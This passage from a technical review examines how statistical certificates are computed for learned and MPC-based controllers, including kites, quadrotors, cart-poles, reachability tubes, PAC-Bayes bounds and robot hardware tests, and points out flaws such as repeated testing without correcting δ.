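The network with no margin broke the limit in more than half of its flights, but only slightly. Its score gives a certificate that at most 2% of flights drop more than 1.68 m below the limit, a bound that cannot be inferred from its 48% pass rate. The network with a 2 m margin narrowly missed the certificate. With its eight failures, it could be certified at a violation level of 2.4% for the same δ.

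Karg and colleagues preferred the 4 m network because it pulls harder than the 6 m one. Its thrust is 1.5% below that of the network with no margin, a small loss for reducing violations from 728 to three. They also certified that at most 2% of flights average less than 111 kN of thrust, about half of the mean. In the fourth-worst flight, only 0.32 m remained of the 4 m that the MPC kept in reserve. Estimation error, the MPC's simplified view of the uncertainty and the network's inaccuracy used up the other 3.7 m, and the closed-loop test was needed to find out how much they would take.

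### Other winds and a slower processor

Karg and colleagues also tested the 4 m network in 1,388 new scenarios from each of three other distributions, which changed the starting angles, the glide ratio and the average wind.

| Distribution | Flights that stayed above 100 m | Fourth-worst clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (the original test) | 1,385 | 0.32 m |
| Normal | 1,387 | 0.74 m |
| Beta | 1,387 | 0.56 m |
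| Pareto | 1,385 | 0.04 m |

The network would have passed under all four distributions, but each distribution has its own certificate, and the first does not imply the others. The general bound of kε for a changed distribution is uninformative here. The beta distribution covers the same ranges as the uniform one, but with five quantities changing at once, it makes some scenarios about 90 times as likely. The bound is then 90 times 2%, which is more than 100%.

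The alternative distributions are also fairly mild tests. The normal distribution puts most draws near the middle of each range, and only about one glide ratio in 230 falls outside the interval from 4 to 6 that the MPC plans for. The turbulence and measurement noise stayed the same throughout. The results make it less likely that the certificate depends on a peculiarity of the uniform distribution, but they don't show how the kite would perform in gustier wind.

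Karg and colleagues then put the controller on a cheap microcontroller, an ARM Cortex-M3 running at 89 MHz. The network and the filter together used 67 kB of memory and needed at most 63 milliseconds per step, well within the 150 milliseconds between commands. The original test had assumed no computation delay, so they repeated the 1,388 simulated flights with every command delayed by 65 milliseconds, using the 6 m margin.

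This time 1,374 flights stayed above the limit. The paper gives the violation rate as 0.86%, but 14 failures in 1,388 flights is 1.0%. Both figures are below 2%, as Karg and colleagues point out, but an observed rate below ε is not enough for a certificate. The rule allowed only three failures. With 14, the data support a 2% bound with 99.7% confidence instead of the planned 99.9999%. At the planned confidence, they support a bound of about 3%. The same network failed only once without the delay, so a certificate for the policy on a desktop simulator may not hold on the chip that will run it.

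### A certificate that averages two requirements

Some methods train the network without MPC solutions. In *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees*, Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2022) run the network in closed loop with a linear model of the system. They compute the gradient of an MPC cost, plus penalties for breaking limits, with respect to the network's weights, and adjust the weights to reduce the total. Because they have no MPC to compare with, they test the outcome of each run directly.

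They define two indicators for a run. S is 1 if the run ends inside a small target set, which they use as the sign of stability, and C is 1 if the run respects all limits. Each run then scores

A = αS + βC, with α + β = 1

and α = β = ½ by default. They apply Hoeffding's inequality to the average of A and conclude that, with confidence 1 − δ,

Pr[ S = 1 and C = 1 ] ≥ average of A − margin

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the expected value of A, which is α Pr[S = 1] + β Pr[C = 1], not the probability that a run meets both requirements. Consider a policy that always reaches the target set but always breaks a limit on the way. With α = ½, every run scores ½, so with enough runs the formula certifies that the policy meets both requirements almost half the time, when it never does. With α = 0.9, the certified probability would be nearly 90%.

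In every run, A is at least S × C, which is 1 only when the run meets both requirements. The expected value of A is therefore an upper bound on the probability that a run meets both, whereas a certificate requires a lower bound.

A weaker statement can be rescued. A run that fails either requirement loses at least the smaller of the two weights, so

Pr[ S = 0 or C = 0 ] ≤ (1 − expected value of A) / min(α, β)

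If the two requirements have equal weights, an expected score of 99% guarantees that at least 98% of runs meet both. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it guarantees only 90%. Scoring each run 1 if it meets both requirements and 0 otherwise avoids weakening the guarantee and uses the same rollouts. Hoeffding's inequality, or the tighter Clopper-Pearson limit, then directly bounds the probability that a run meets both requirements.

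The second flaw in the validation procedure is that it computes the success rate on the same starting states it used to train the network. The network therefore depends on the test states, so neither inequality applies. If the test fails, the procedure draws more states and repeats both the training and the test. Drawing new starting states for the test after training would solve this and add little computation, since a run of a linear model takes almost no time.

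Once the reactor reaches the target set, Hertneck and colleagues switch to a linear controller designed to hold it there. Drgoňa and colleagues keep using the network, and assume that inside the set it stays within limits and never moves the system away from the target, as measured by a suitable function. A rollout that stops when the system reaches the set doesn't test this assumption, but Drgoňa and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for it that an engineer could check separately.

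However, testing the outcome has two advantages over testing imitation. A network passes if it follows a safe trajectory, even one that differs from the MPC's, and the test doesn't require solving the MPC problem.

### Safety from a filter, performance from statistics

In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) also train their networks through a model of the system. They don't need statistics to show that the system stays within limits, because they use a safety filter that Hose and colleagues developed for networks trained by imitation.

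At every step, the network outputs a plan of commands over the horizon. The filter simulates the plan with the model and accepts it if it stays within all limits, ends in a terminal region and has an objective value at most slightly higher than that of a stored backup plan. Otherwise, the filter uses the backup, which is the plan chosen at the previous step with its first command removed and one command from a simple terminal controller added at the end.

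The proof is by induction. Suppose that the current plan respects the limits and ends in the terminal region. After one step the system is exactly where the plan predicted, so the rest of the plan is still valid, and the terminal controller extends it by a step without leaving the region. There is always a valid plan to fall back on, provided there was one at the start. Convergence follows from the cost. Let V(t) be the cost of the chosen plan and ℓ(t) the part of it incurred at step t. The backup at the next step costs at most V(t) − ℓ(t), and an accepted proposal may cost up to 0.9 ℓ(t) more than that, so

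V(t+1) ≤ V(t) − 0.1 ℓ(t)

Since V can never be negative, ℓ has to shrink to zero, and the state goes to the target with it.

This argument does not rely on any property of the network. An untrained network would be just as safe, because the filter would reject its bad plans. Training still matters. Without the filter, the networks broke a limit in 0.6% to 7.0% of the runs, depending on the system.

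Simulated runs can then be used to estimate how often the filter uses the network's plan and how much the cost of a run differs from that of the exact MPC. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1 for each run, so Hoeffding's inequality can bound their averages. Clement and colleagues simulated 3,000 runs per network on each of four systems: a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a robot arm reaching into a shelf. For each of the arm networks, they certified with 95% confidence that the filter applies at least 94.3% of the plans on average and that the average cost gap is at most 2.8%.

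The Hoeffding margin accounts for 2.5 percentage points of that 2.8%, and the observed gap is only a few tenths of a percent. The bound is also on the average cost gap, so it would allow one run in ten to have a gap of 28%.

The share of the network's plans that the filter accepts depends heavily on the filter's tolerance. On the arm, the filter used 4.4% of the plans when it accepted only those with a cost no higher than the backup's, and 97.1% with the tolerance. However, a high share does not mean that the network helps. When the first plan on the arm was an MPC solution, the backup alone matched the exact MPC's cost, while the filtered network's cost was 0.26% higher. The network did help on the arm when the first plan was valid but inefficient, reducing the excess cost over the MPC from 71% with the backup alone to 5.3%.

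Training through the model also avoided a problem with demonstrations. The arm's training states all had zero joint velocity, so networks that imitated the MPC's solutions at those states had no examples of plans that start with the arm in motion. Without the filter, they reached the target in none of the test runs. The networks trained through the model reached it in 91.3%. Clement and colleagues still used the MPC solver to discard starting states for which no valid plan exists.

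The guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions. The model has to be exact and the measurements free of error, since the backup is valid only if the system ends up where the plan predicted. The terminal controller must also hold the system in its region. Clement and colleagues establish this for the vehicle and the arm, but for the quadcopter and the chain of masses they only checked a dense set of samples, so the guarantee there is conditional. Their simulations used the filter's model as the simulated system, and no filtered run broke a limit. The theorem predicts this result, so it mainly confirms that the software does what the proof describes.

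Clement and colleagues added measurement noise in a separate test of the arm, without the filter. The networks kept their 91.3% success rate with errors of up to 10 milliradians in the joint angles and 10 milliradians per second in the joint speeds, while the exact MPC's success rate fell by 49 percentage points with errors a tenth as large. They note that these results do not extend the guarantee to uncertain measurements.

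## Studies that train a policy and certify it in the same loop

An engineer can retrain a policy on the scenarios it failed and test it again. Several teams have automated this cycle with programs that search for a policy, test it, learn from the failures and stop as soon as a policy passes. This changes the statistical analysis, because the policy depends on the results of earlier tests and the engineer receives only a policy that passed.

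### Why a training scenario cannot serve as a test

The scenario approach does let an engineer design and certify with the same samples, but the number of samples grows with the number of design variables, d. For a convex problem, a common version of the theorem asks for

N = (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

In a convex problem with d variables, at most d of the sampled constraints determine the solution. Deleting the others would not change it, so they work like a test that the solution has passed.

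For a network with 10,000 weights and ε = δ = 1%, the formula requires about two million scenarios. The tighter formula of Alamo and colleagues, with d − 1 tolerated failures, still requires about 1.03 million. Even two million scenarios would not certify a neural policy, because training is not convex and the number of influential scenarios can exceed 10,000.

In the loops described below, the training step outputs a policy only if it meets the specification on every training scenario. The pass rate on those scenarios is therefore always 100%, so testing the policy requires new scenarios.

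### Feeding the failures back into training

Esposito, Leva and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees*, combined simulation, black-box search and a statistical test to design an industrial control system. Their model had 1,276 equations, and the search took a few hours on an ordinary workstation. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, adapted this loop to neural networks, which have far more parameters to search over. It works as follows:

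1. Draw a batch of scenarios and use clustering to pick a small, representative training set.
2. Adjust the network until it meets every constraint on every scenario in the set. Record β, the lowest total reward that it earns on any of them.
3. Draw fresh scenarios and simulate them. A scenario counts as a failure if the policy breaks a constraint or earns less than β, reduced by a small tolerance.
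4. If there are failures, add them to the training set and return to step 2. If there are none, stop and issue the certificate.

The search in step 2 is an evolution strategy, which needs only a single score for each rollout and no gradients through the network or the physics. The algorithm draws a random vector ζ as long as the list of weights, and creates two copies of the policy, one with a small multiple of ζ added to its weights and one with the same multiple subtracted. It runs both copies and compares their scores, h⁺ and h⁻. After doing this for t/2 random vectors, it moves the weights in the direction

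g = (1/t) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻) ζ

so vectors that helped pull the weights towards them and vectors that hurt push them away. The score h is the total reward minus a penalty for broken constraints, and the algorithm adjusts the size of the penalty as training goes on. To save time, it runs the copies only on the scenarios that the current policy handles worst.

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci tested the method on simulated walking robots, with ε = δ = 1%. The policies had to keep the robots out of states that the simulator classes as unhealthy, such as a fall. For comparison, they ran the safety part of the same test on 25 published policies other researchers had trained with standard reinforcement learning. Only six passed, and all four policies for the humanoid, the hardest robot, failed.

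The certified humanoid policy had a reward bound of 12,240, higher than the average rewards other studies report on that task. The bound for the four-legged "ant" policy was 6,505, below the best published average of 10,133. These comparisons understate the certified policies' performance, because at most 1% of their runs fall below the bound, while the other figures are averages.

The paper also claims that the humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state, which is more than the certificate supports. The test found no falls in well over 1,000 random runs, but a policy that falls in one run out of a thousand could easily produce that result.

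The approach requires a lot of computation. The humanoid policy took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or about 10,900 hours on one core. The standard methods took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics card.

### Growing the quadrotor's operating region

In the quadrotor study, Curcio and colleagues added an outer loop that enlarges the operating region. They start from a region in which a simple controller provably works. To find it, they approximate the drone by a linear model and choose a linear feedback law and a matrix P for which sᵀPs shrinks at every step, where s is the state. The starting region is the ellipsoid sᵀPs ≤ 1, since a state inside it can never leave. They also require the limits on position, speed, tilt and thrust to hold throughout the ellipsoid. This standard Lyapunov stability argument holds only for the linear model.

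The neural policy must first pass certification on this ellipsoid. The program then lengthens one of the ellipsoid's axes, retrains the policy on the larger region and tests it again. If a policy passes, the program keeps the new region and moves to the next axis. If no policy passes, it returns to the last certified policy and locks that axis. The procedure ends once every axis is locked.

Besides the quadrotor, Curcio and colleagues used a cart-pole, in which a cart on a rail has to balance an upright pole and move to a commanded position. The final region was 6.14 times the size of the original for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, both regions became about 57% wider per direction on average, and the quadrotor's ratio is larger because it has twelve state variables while the cart-pole has four.

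Curcio and colleagues trained one policy without noise and another with noise in its observations and commands. They compared both with four policies based on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, all trained in simulators with randomised physics. The table gives the violation rates from the statistical test in the original and enlarged regions.

| Policy | Cart-pole, original | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, original | Quadrotor, enlarged |
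|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, trained without noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Certified, trained with noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC with a stability term in the reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with adaptive penalties for violations | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| Linear controller plus a learned correction | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

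The zeros are observed rates, and the certificate is still 1%. The controller in the last row starts from the linear controller with the Lyapunov proof, and the learned correction made it fail in one in seven quadrotor flights in the region where that proof applied.

The average reward of all four SAC policies had levelled off during training, the usual sign of convergence, but their worst runs were still very poor. Plain SAC received a reward of 7.62 in its worst cart-pole run on the original region, while the policy trained without noise had a certified minimum of 452.55.

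The comparison is unequal, though. Curcio and colleagues used up to 1,000 cores for 14.3 hours on the noise-free quadrotor policy and 31.5 hours on the noisy one. Each SAC policy trained for a million steps, which took about ten hours on one core, and none of them learned from its own test failures. The table supports the claim that ordinary training alone does not reach a 1% violation rate, but it doesn't show that evolution strategies are better than SAC with the same compute, or that SAC would fail in the same loop.

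A certificate for the enlarged region also implies less about the original one. The original ellipsoid takes up only 0.45% of the enlarged quadrotor region, so a 1% certificate for the whole region gives no bound there. For the cart-pole, the original region is about 16% of the enlarged one, so the certificate still caps the violation probability there at 6.14%. Curcio and colleagues report a clean test on the original quadrotor region. However, the noise-free policy's guaranteed reward is lower on that region than on the enlarged one (447.90 against 459.86), which suggests that the two figures come from policies at different stages. Testing the final policy again on the original region would show whether the clean result holds for it.

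### The certified policies on real machines

Curcio and colleagues then ran both certified policies and the linear controller on a physical cart-pole and quadrotor, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. The table shows how many steps each controller took to settle the cart-pole. A run lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds.

| Starting displacement | Fan | Linear controller | Certified, no training noise | Certified, with training noise |
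|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | Off | 953 | 770 | 58 |
| 0.20 m | Off | 1,000 | 699 | 72 |
| 0.28 m | Off | 967 | 941 | 85 |
| 0.10 m | On | 922 | 910 | 72 |
| 0.20 m | On | 969 | 948 | 86 |
| 0.28 m | On | 118 | 1,000 | 62 |

The two neural policies had the same ε and δ, but on the real machine one settled in under two seconds and the other took 14 seconds or more. The certificate could not show this difference because it covered only safety limits and a minimum total reward, and both policies met those requirements in simulation. The difference came from training noise, which had made the slower policy less sensitive to errors.

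The quadrotor had to fly through a sequence of waypoints, receiving each one when it reached the previous one. Before the real flights, the team ran each controller three times in a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer, where the three controllers performed similarly. On the real drone, the policy trained with noise tracked the waypoints most accurately, with and without the fan. The policy trained without noise finished faster but overshot more. The linear controller was slow in still air and failed with the fan on.

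These runs do not establish a bound. The table lists six cart-pole results for each neural policy. Even if those had been random draws from one distribution, six successes would only show, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is below 54%. But the team chose the displacements, and the simulated disturbances did not include the fan. The waypoint task also does not meet the certificate's conditions, because each leg starts wherever the last one ended.

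Curcio and colleagues deployed only controllers with a proof or a certificate, so the SAC policies never ran on hardware. The experiment therefore cannot show whether certified policies transfer better than uncertified ones.

The most useful comparison is with the first-stage policies, which held certificates for the original small region. On the real cart-pole, the first-stage policy trained without noise could not balance the pole. In the manufacturer's simulator, neither first-stage quadrotor policy finished the course, and the one trained with noise crashed after a promising start. These policies had 1% certificates but failed almost immediately on a system slightly different from the one in the test.

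Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the certified region is a practical measure of whether a policy is ready to deploy. This is plausible because a policy that can recover from more extreme states has more room for error. But the final policies had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios, and the study compares only two stages on two systems. Some of the failed runs may have left the small region, and the first-stage certificate does not apply outside it. To separate region size from training time, one could train a policy for just as long on the small region and test whether it transfers.

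### Twenty attempts at one certificate

With ε = δ = 1%, the zero-failure test takes 459 rollouts, and a policy with a violation probability barely above 1% passes it about 0.99% of the time. If a loop tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0099)²⁰ ≈ 18%

The loop trains and tests policies until one passes, then reports 99% confidence. It tests each new policy on fresh scenarios, so each test is valid on its own, but repeated testing can raise the chance of wrongly certifying a policy above 1%.

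The risk falls quickly for policies that are clearly worse than the limit:

| True violation probability of each policy | Chance of passing one test of 459 | Chance that at least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 1% | 0.99% | 18% |
| 1.5% | 0.10% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 0.009% | 0.19% |

So 18% is the worst case, and policies that wrongly pass usually exceed the limit only slightly. By the union bound, after 20 tests of 459 rollouts an engineer can still claim with 99% confidence that the violation probability is below 1.64%. A bad policy is more likely to pass in a loop that enlarges the operating region, because the loop keeps expanding the region until policies start to fail and so produces many policies close to the limit.

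The remedy is to divide δ among the attempts. This works even though each policy depends on earlier results, as long as every test uses new scenarios. With 20 planned attempts and an overall δ of 1%, each test gets 0.05% and needs 757 clean rollouts instead of 459. If the number of attempts is not fixed in advance, the kth test can get δ/(k(k + 1)) here too. The first test then needs 528 rollouts and the twentieth needs 1,060.

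Making δ tiny from the start is even simpler. With δ = 10⁻⁸ per test, 1,833 clean rollouts are enough, and a million attempts would still leave the overall risk at 1%. The engineer can also treat the loop purely as training, then run one new test on the final policy, with the number of rollouts fixed in advance, and report the Clopper-Pearson limit whatever its value. That test needs no correction, provided the engineer does not return the policy to the loop after a disappointing result.

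Neither Curcio paper describes such a correction. *SMC-ES* uses the same ε and δ in every test, and its proof that the certificate holds for the output considers only the last test. The quadrotor study restarts each test and states that the guarantee applies only to the final policy that passes. Restarting gives each test fresh scenarios, but it does not account for the earlier attempts, because the final policy was chosen because it passed.

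In practice the error is probably small. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci report well over 1,000 consecutive runs without a violation for each certified policy. A policy with a violation probability of 1% would pass 1,000 runs only 0.0043% of the time, so even with 231 attempts the overall risk of certifying such a policy would stay below 1%. The quadrotor study uses the same kind of test. If its tests were as long, its 1% certificates would still hold after the correction unless the loop made several hundred attempts. Readers could check this if studies reported the number of attempts next to ε and δ.

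### Trimming the region to fit the policy

Curcio and colleagues change the policy until it suits the region. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal instead keep the policy and shrink the region until failures are rare enough.

Their region comes from reachability analysis, which computes the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a system will eventually enter an unsafe state despite the best possible control. A safe system stays out of this tube. The classical method solves an equation on a grid over the state space and becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions. For larger systems, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* recommends learned methods, partly because they need less manual tuning.

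Lin and Bansal use a network that learns a value for every state, which is the smallest margin to a collision that the best controller could keep from there. A positive value should mean that the state is safe. The network also supplies the policy, which steers in the direction in which the value rises fastest. Because the network makes mistakes, some states with a positive value lead to collisions. The engineer therefore raises the threshold from zero to, say, 0.1, which shrinks the accepted region from its edges inwards.

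An earlier version of the method raised the threshold until no sampled state in the region led to a collision, so one misjudged state deep inside the region could force the engineer to discard most of it. The newer version allows k unsafe samples out of N and uses the binomial tail to find ε.

The running example has three cars that move at constant speed, can only steer, and must stay 0.25 apart, giving nine state variables in total. Of about 3.7 million sampled starting states simulated under the policy, 731 led to collisions. With δ = 10⁻¹⁶, this certifies that at most 0.026% of the region is unsafe. The method that allows no collisions certified a bound of 0.001%, but accepting the weaker level let Lin and Bansal increase the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81.

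Their simulation has no random disturbances, so ε directly limits the unsafe fraction of the region. They list worst-case disturbances as future work.

Setting δ to 10⁻¹⁶ loosens the bound only slightly. At 90% confidence, the same 731 collisions would give a bound of about 0.021% instead of 0.026%. The small δ also leaves room for repeated attempts. An engineer who tries thousands of thresholds and keeps the one with the best trade-off between size and safety multiplies the risk of a false certificate by the number of thresholds, but 10⁻¹⁶ times a few thousand is still negligible.

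Where the learned values are poor, trimming alone removes too much, so Lin and Bansal also retrain the value network. They simulate the policy from many states, record the margin it achieves, and fit the network to these results. In the fit, an error that makes a state look safer than it is counts 1,000 times as much as one that makes it look more dangerous. Retraining improves the estimate of where the policy works but leaves the policy unchanged. Lin and Bansal then use the sampled test to find the largest region with ε at most 0.01%.

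| System | Certified volume before retraining | Certified volume after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 0.782 | 0.80 |
| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last case, the original values were so inaccurate that no threshold gave a region with the required safety, although the policy worked from a sizeable set of states. For the rocket without no-go zones, the gain was mostly in one part of the state space, where trajectories left the area the network had trained on, so the values were wrong. Retraining on rollouts corrected the errors because a rollout doesn't depend on the learned values at intermediate states.

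After retraining, the certificate has to come from states that played no part in the fit or in choosing among the fitted networks.

### Learning inside a tested margin

Krasowski and colleagues run a test both before and after training. They start with a controller that is safe but slow or clumsy, and use reinforcement learning to improve it within limits.

In the first step, they add a random disturbance, drawn uniformly from a box, to every command of the safe controller and simulate many runs. If the lowest robustness over all runs is zero or more, the safe controller tolerates disturbances of that size with high probability. They repeatedly enlarge the box until the test fails and keep the largest box that passed.

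In the second step, a learning agent chooses a correction at every moment, within the same box around the safe command. Because the box provides safety, the reward can be designed mainly for performance. The third step repeats the sampled STL test on the trained agent, using new runs with no random disturbance.

The third step is necessary because the first does not cover the agent's behaviour. Random disturbances largely cancel out over a run, while an agent can push in the same direction at every step. Over 100 steps, disturbances drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 typically add up to about 6 in either direction, but an agent that always chooses 1 reaches 100. A random test would practically never produce that sequence. Krasowski and colleagues therefore say that the first result will probably carry over to the learned agent but that they still have to verify it.

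The search for the largest box also tests repeatedly at the same ε and number of runs, so the chosen box may be slightly too big. This doesn't affect the validity of the final certificate, which depends only on the third step, but it makes the agent more likely to fail that step. If the engineer then shrinks the box, retrains the agent and tests again, all attempts at the third step must share one δ, as in any other loop.

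### Bounds that need no held-out scenarios

All these methods keep their training and test scenarios apart. When scenarios come from a simulator, that costs only computing time. When they are recordings of real disturbances, such as a few hundred measured gusts, setting some aside leaves fewer to learn from. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the expected cost of a controller using the same data that trained it. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the learning-theory term for a bound with an ε and a δ.)

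The engineer has to treat the controller as random. Before seeing any data, the engineer fixes a prior distribution P over the network's weights, then after training on the data chooses a posterior distribution Q that favours weights with a low cost, and draws one controller from Q. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the theorem that covers this single controller. Older versions bound the average over all of Q, which would mean averaging the commands of many controllers at every step.

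For N recorded disturbance sequences and a cost between 0 and C per run, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

expected cost ≤ average cost on the data + (1/λ) [ ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) + ln(1/δ) ] + λC²/(8N)

where θ is the controller drawn and λ is a positive number that the engineer fixes in advance. The ratio Q(θ)/P(θ) measures how much more likely the training has made this controller than it was under the prior. Data that only confirm what the engineer already believed leave the ratio near 1, and the logarithm near zero. Data that single out one unusual controller make the ratio large, and the bound gets worse.

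With the best choice of λ, the margin above the average cost is

C √( [ ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) + ln(1/δ) ] / (2N) )

If Q equals P, the engineer has learned nothing, and this is exactly the one-sided Hoeffding margin for a controller chosen without looking at the data. The extra logarithm accounts for learning from the data and generalises the union bound. If the prior gives equal weight to M controllers and the posterior picks one of them, the ratio is M and the logarithm is ln M. A network's weights vary continuously, so any exact setting has probability zero under the prior, and the ratio is infinite if Q concentrates on it. The method therefore needs a spread-out Q and a random draw.

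The table gives the margin for 1,000 recorded sequences, C = 1 and δ = 1%.

| ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) | Margin above the average cost on the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 |
| 4.6 | 0.068 |
| 20 | 0.111 |
| 500 | 0.502 |

Training on 500 of the sequences and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the other 500 would also give a margin of 0.068. At this δ, PAC-Bayes gives a smaller margin than the even split only if the logarithm is below 4.6, which means that training has made the chosen controller less than 100 times as likely as it was before. Above 4.6, PAC-Bayes still has the advantage that the controller learns from all 1,000 sequences.

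The Gibbs posterior minimises the bound on average. It weights each controller by its prior probability times exp(−λ × its average cost on the data). Substituting this posterior into the theorem cancels the average cost, so the upper bound is the same for every controller the engineer might draw. It depends only on how well the prior's controllers do on the data overall. If 1% of the prior consists of controllers with an average cost of at most 0.05, then with 1,000 sequences and a suitable λ, the bound on the expected cost is at most 0.118. If only one part in 10²⁰ of the prior is that good, the bound rises only to 0.209. A vague prior is therefore acceptable, as long as it gives some weight to good controllers.

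Computing this bound exactly requires averaging over every controller in the prior, which is impractical for neural networks, so Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues derive a looser bound that is easier to compute. They also approximate the posterior so they can sample from it. The theorem holds for any posterior Q, including an approximate one, but the engineer must know the probability density of the distribution that produced the controller.

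They also propose learning the prior from data to tighten the bound. The theorem requires the prior to be independent of the N sequences in the bound, so the prior must be learned from other data, which gives up part of the advantage over a held-out test.

Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues build their controllers so that every choice of weights keeps the closed loop stable. The controller uses a model of the system to work out which disturbance has just acted, then passes the result through a network that cannot turn a fading signal into a growing one. Stability therefore holds for any controller drawn from Q, without a statistical argument. The proof requires an exact model of a system that is already stable or that a simpler controller has stabilised. It also assumes disturbances with finite total energy, which excludes the independent Gaussian noise that many simulators use.

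The other feature is a bounded cost. The theorem needs an upper limit C on the cost, but a quadratic cost can grow without bound when a run goes badly, so they replace the cost L with C tanh(L/γ), where γ is a reference cost such as that of an uncontrolled, noise-free run. The new cost rises steadily until L reaches about γ and then flattens out, so all runs with very high L count about the same.

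The result bounds an average cost, so it limits the risk of unsafe runs only indirectly. If the expected cost is at most 0.118 on a scale with C = 1, at most about 15.5% of runs can have an original cost above γ. To bound the violation probability directly, an engineer could give each run a cost of 1 if it breaks the specification and 0 otherwise, but the margin would still shrink only like 1/√N. Reducing it to one percentage point at δ = 1% takes about 23,000 sequences even if training adds nothing to the bound, and about 123,000 if the logarithm that accounts for training is 20. For a fixed policy, 459 fresh sequences without a failure are enough to certify a violation probability of at most 1% at the same δ.

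The random draw also has to happen only once. If an engineer draws 20 controllers from Q, compares them on the data and keeps the best, any of the 20 bounds could be false, so each has to use δ/20 instead of δ.

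## Tests on physical robots

Almost all the certificates described so far bound the failure rate of simulated runs. Anyone relying on a real machine also needs to know whether any of the rollouts behind a bound ran on the hardware, how many did, and whether a neural network was in control. For example, Curcio and colleagues flew neural policies on a real quadrotor, but their 1% certificate came only from simulated flights.

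### A robot arm controlled by a network

*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (Nubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) applies Hertneck and colleagues' method, previously tested on a simulated reactor, to a real robot arm, a KUKA LBR4+ with seven joints. A person moves a target point, and the tip of the arm has to follow it without exceeding a joint limit or hitting an obstacle.

The arm's built-in controllers accept joint accelerations as commands but do not carry them out exactly. To measure the error, Nubert and colleagues compared the arm's motion in each step with the model's prediction. The largest deviation was 0.06, and they designed the MPC for 0.1 as a precaution. Like the reactor's MPC, the arm's MPC plans with limits that tighten over the horizon, here in proportion to w, a bound on the error a single step can add.

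The guarantee depends on the real arm only through w. The largest of a finite set of measurements can be lower than the true maximum, and Nubert and colleagues give no violation level or confidence for theirs, so the increase from 0.06 to 0.1 is engineering judgement. It seems to have been enough for the MPC, which never came close to hitting an obstacle in thousands of runs on the arm. But the MPC could issue a new command only every 0.4 seconds.

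A network that replaces the MPC adds an error of its own. Hertneck and colleagues' test limits the difference between the two commands. Nubert and colleagues instead limit the difference between the next states that the commands lead to:

distance between f(x, u_network) and f(x, u_MPC) ≤ w − w_model

Here f is the model, and w_model is the part of w set aside for the arm's deviation from the model. By the triangle inequality, the arm then ends each step within w of the state that the MPC predicted, so the MPC's guarantees carry over. The condition is less strict than the original because a wrong command counts only to the extent that it moves the arm. It also allows for model mismatch, which the reactor test left out. However, the network's error and the model mismatch must together stay within w. A larger w allows larger network errors but tightens the limits further, which leaves the MPC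 fewer possible plans.

Nubert and colleagues planned to repeat the reactor's validation test in simulation with this condition. In the paper's illustration, an observed success rate of 99% over about 26,500 simulated runs would certify a true rate of at least 98% with 99% confidence. The network did not reach that stage. It had 20 hidden layers and about five million weights, and it learned from 50 million MPC solutions for a simplified task in which the arm only had to avoid hitting itself. It met the condition at about 90% of the sampled points, but Nubert and colleagues do not report how many points they sampled.

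A run passes only if all its points pass. At one command every 40 milliseconds, a four-second run has 100 points. With 90% of points passing, only about 0.003% of such runs would pass if failures were independent. The real share should be much higher because failures probably cluster in a few difficult runs. Still, Nubert and colleagues accept that 90% is too low to guarantee whole trajectories, so the network has no certificate.

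The network still did well on the arm. It computed a command in 1 millisecond, 200 times faster than the MPC, and the arm responded to a new target within 40 milliseconds instead of 400 to 800. Nubert and colleagues saw no failures but don't say how many times they ran the network. The commanded accelerations sometimes exceeded the limit, mainly because the feedback law amplified measurement noise. The validation simulator had no measurement noise, so even a network that passed the test could have exceeded the limit on the arm.

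### One failure in a hundred runs

The Robotarium's wheeled robots have both a simulator and a physical arena, so the same test can run on each. Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, did this with three robots, again under a conventional control law with a collision filter. Let h be the smallest distance between any two robots minus the required spacing. From the sampled runs, they compute the largest γ for which every step satisfies

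h(next state) ≥ γ |h(current state)|

If γ is zero or more, no sampled run broke the spacing requirement. A value of 0.95 means the spare distance never shrank by more than 5% in one step. The same test was also run on a real four-legged robot, which had to stay 0.35 m from four obstacles under an existing controller, again not a neural network. The last column of the table is a recalculation that counts each run once and bounds the share of runs that break the requirement, at the same confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶.

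| System | Runs | Runs that broke the requirement | γ | Published ε | ε with each run counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotarium simulator | 100 | 0 | 0.953 | 0.14% | 12.9% |
| Robotarium hardware | 100 | 1 | −3.057 | 0.14% | 15.4% |
| Quadruped hardware | 50 | 0 | 0.393 | 0.19% | 24.1% |

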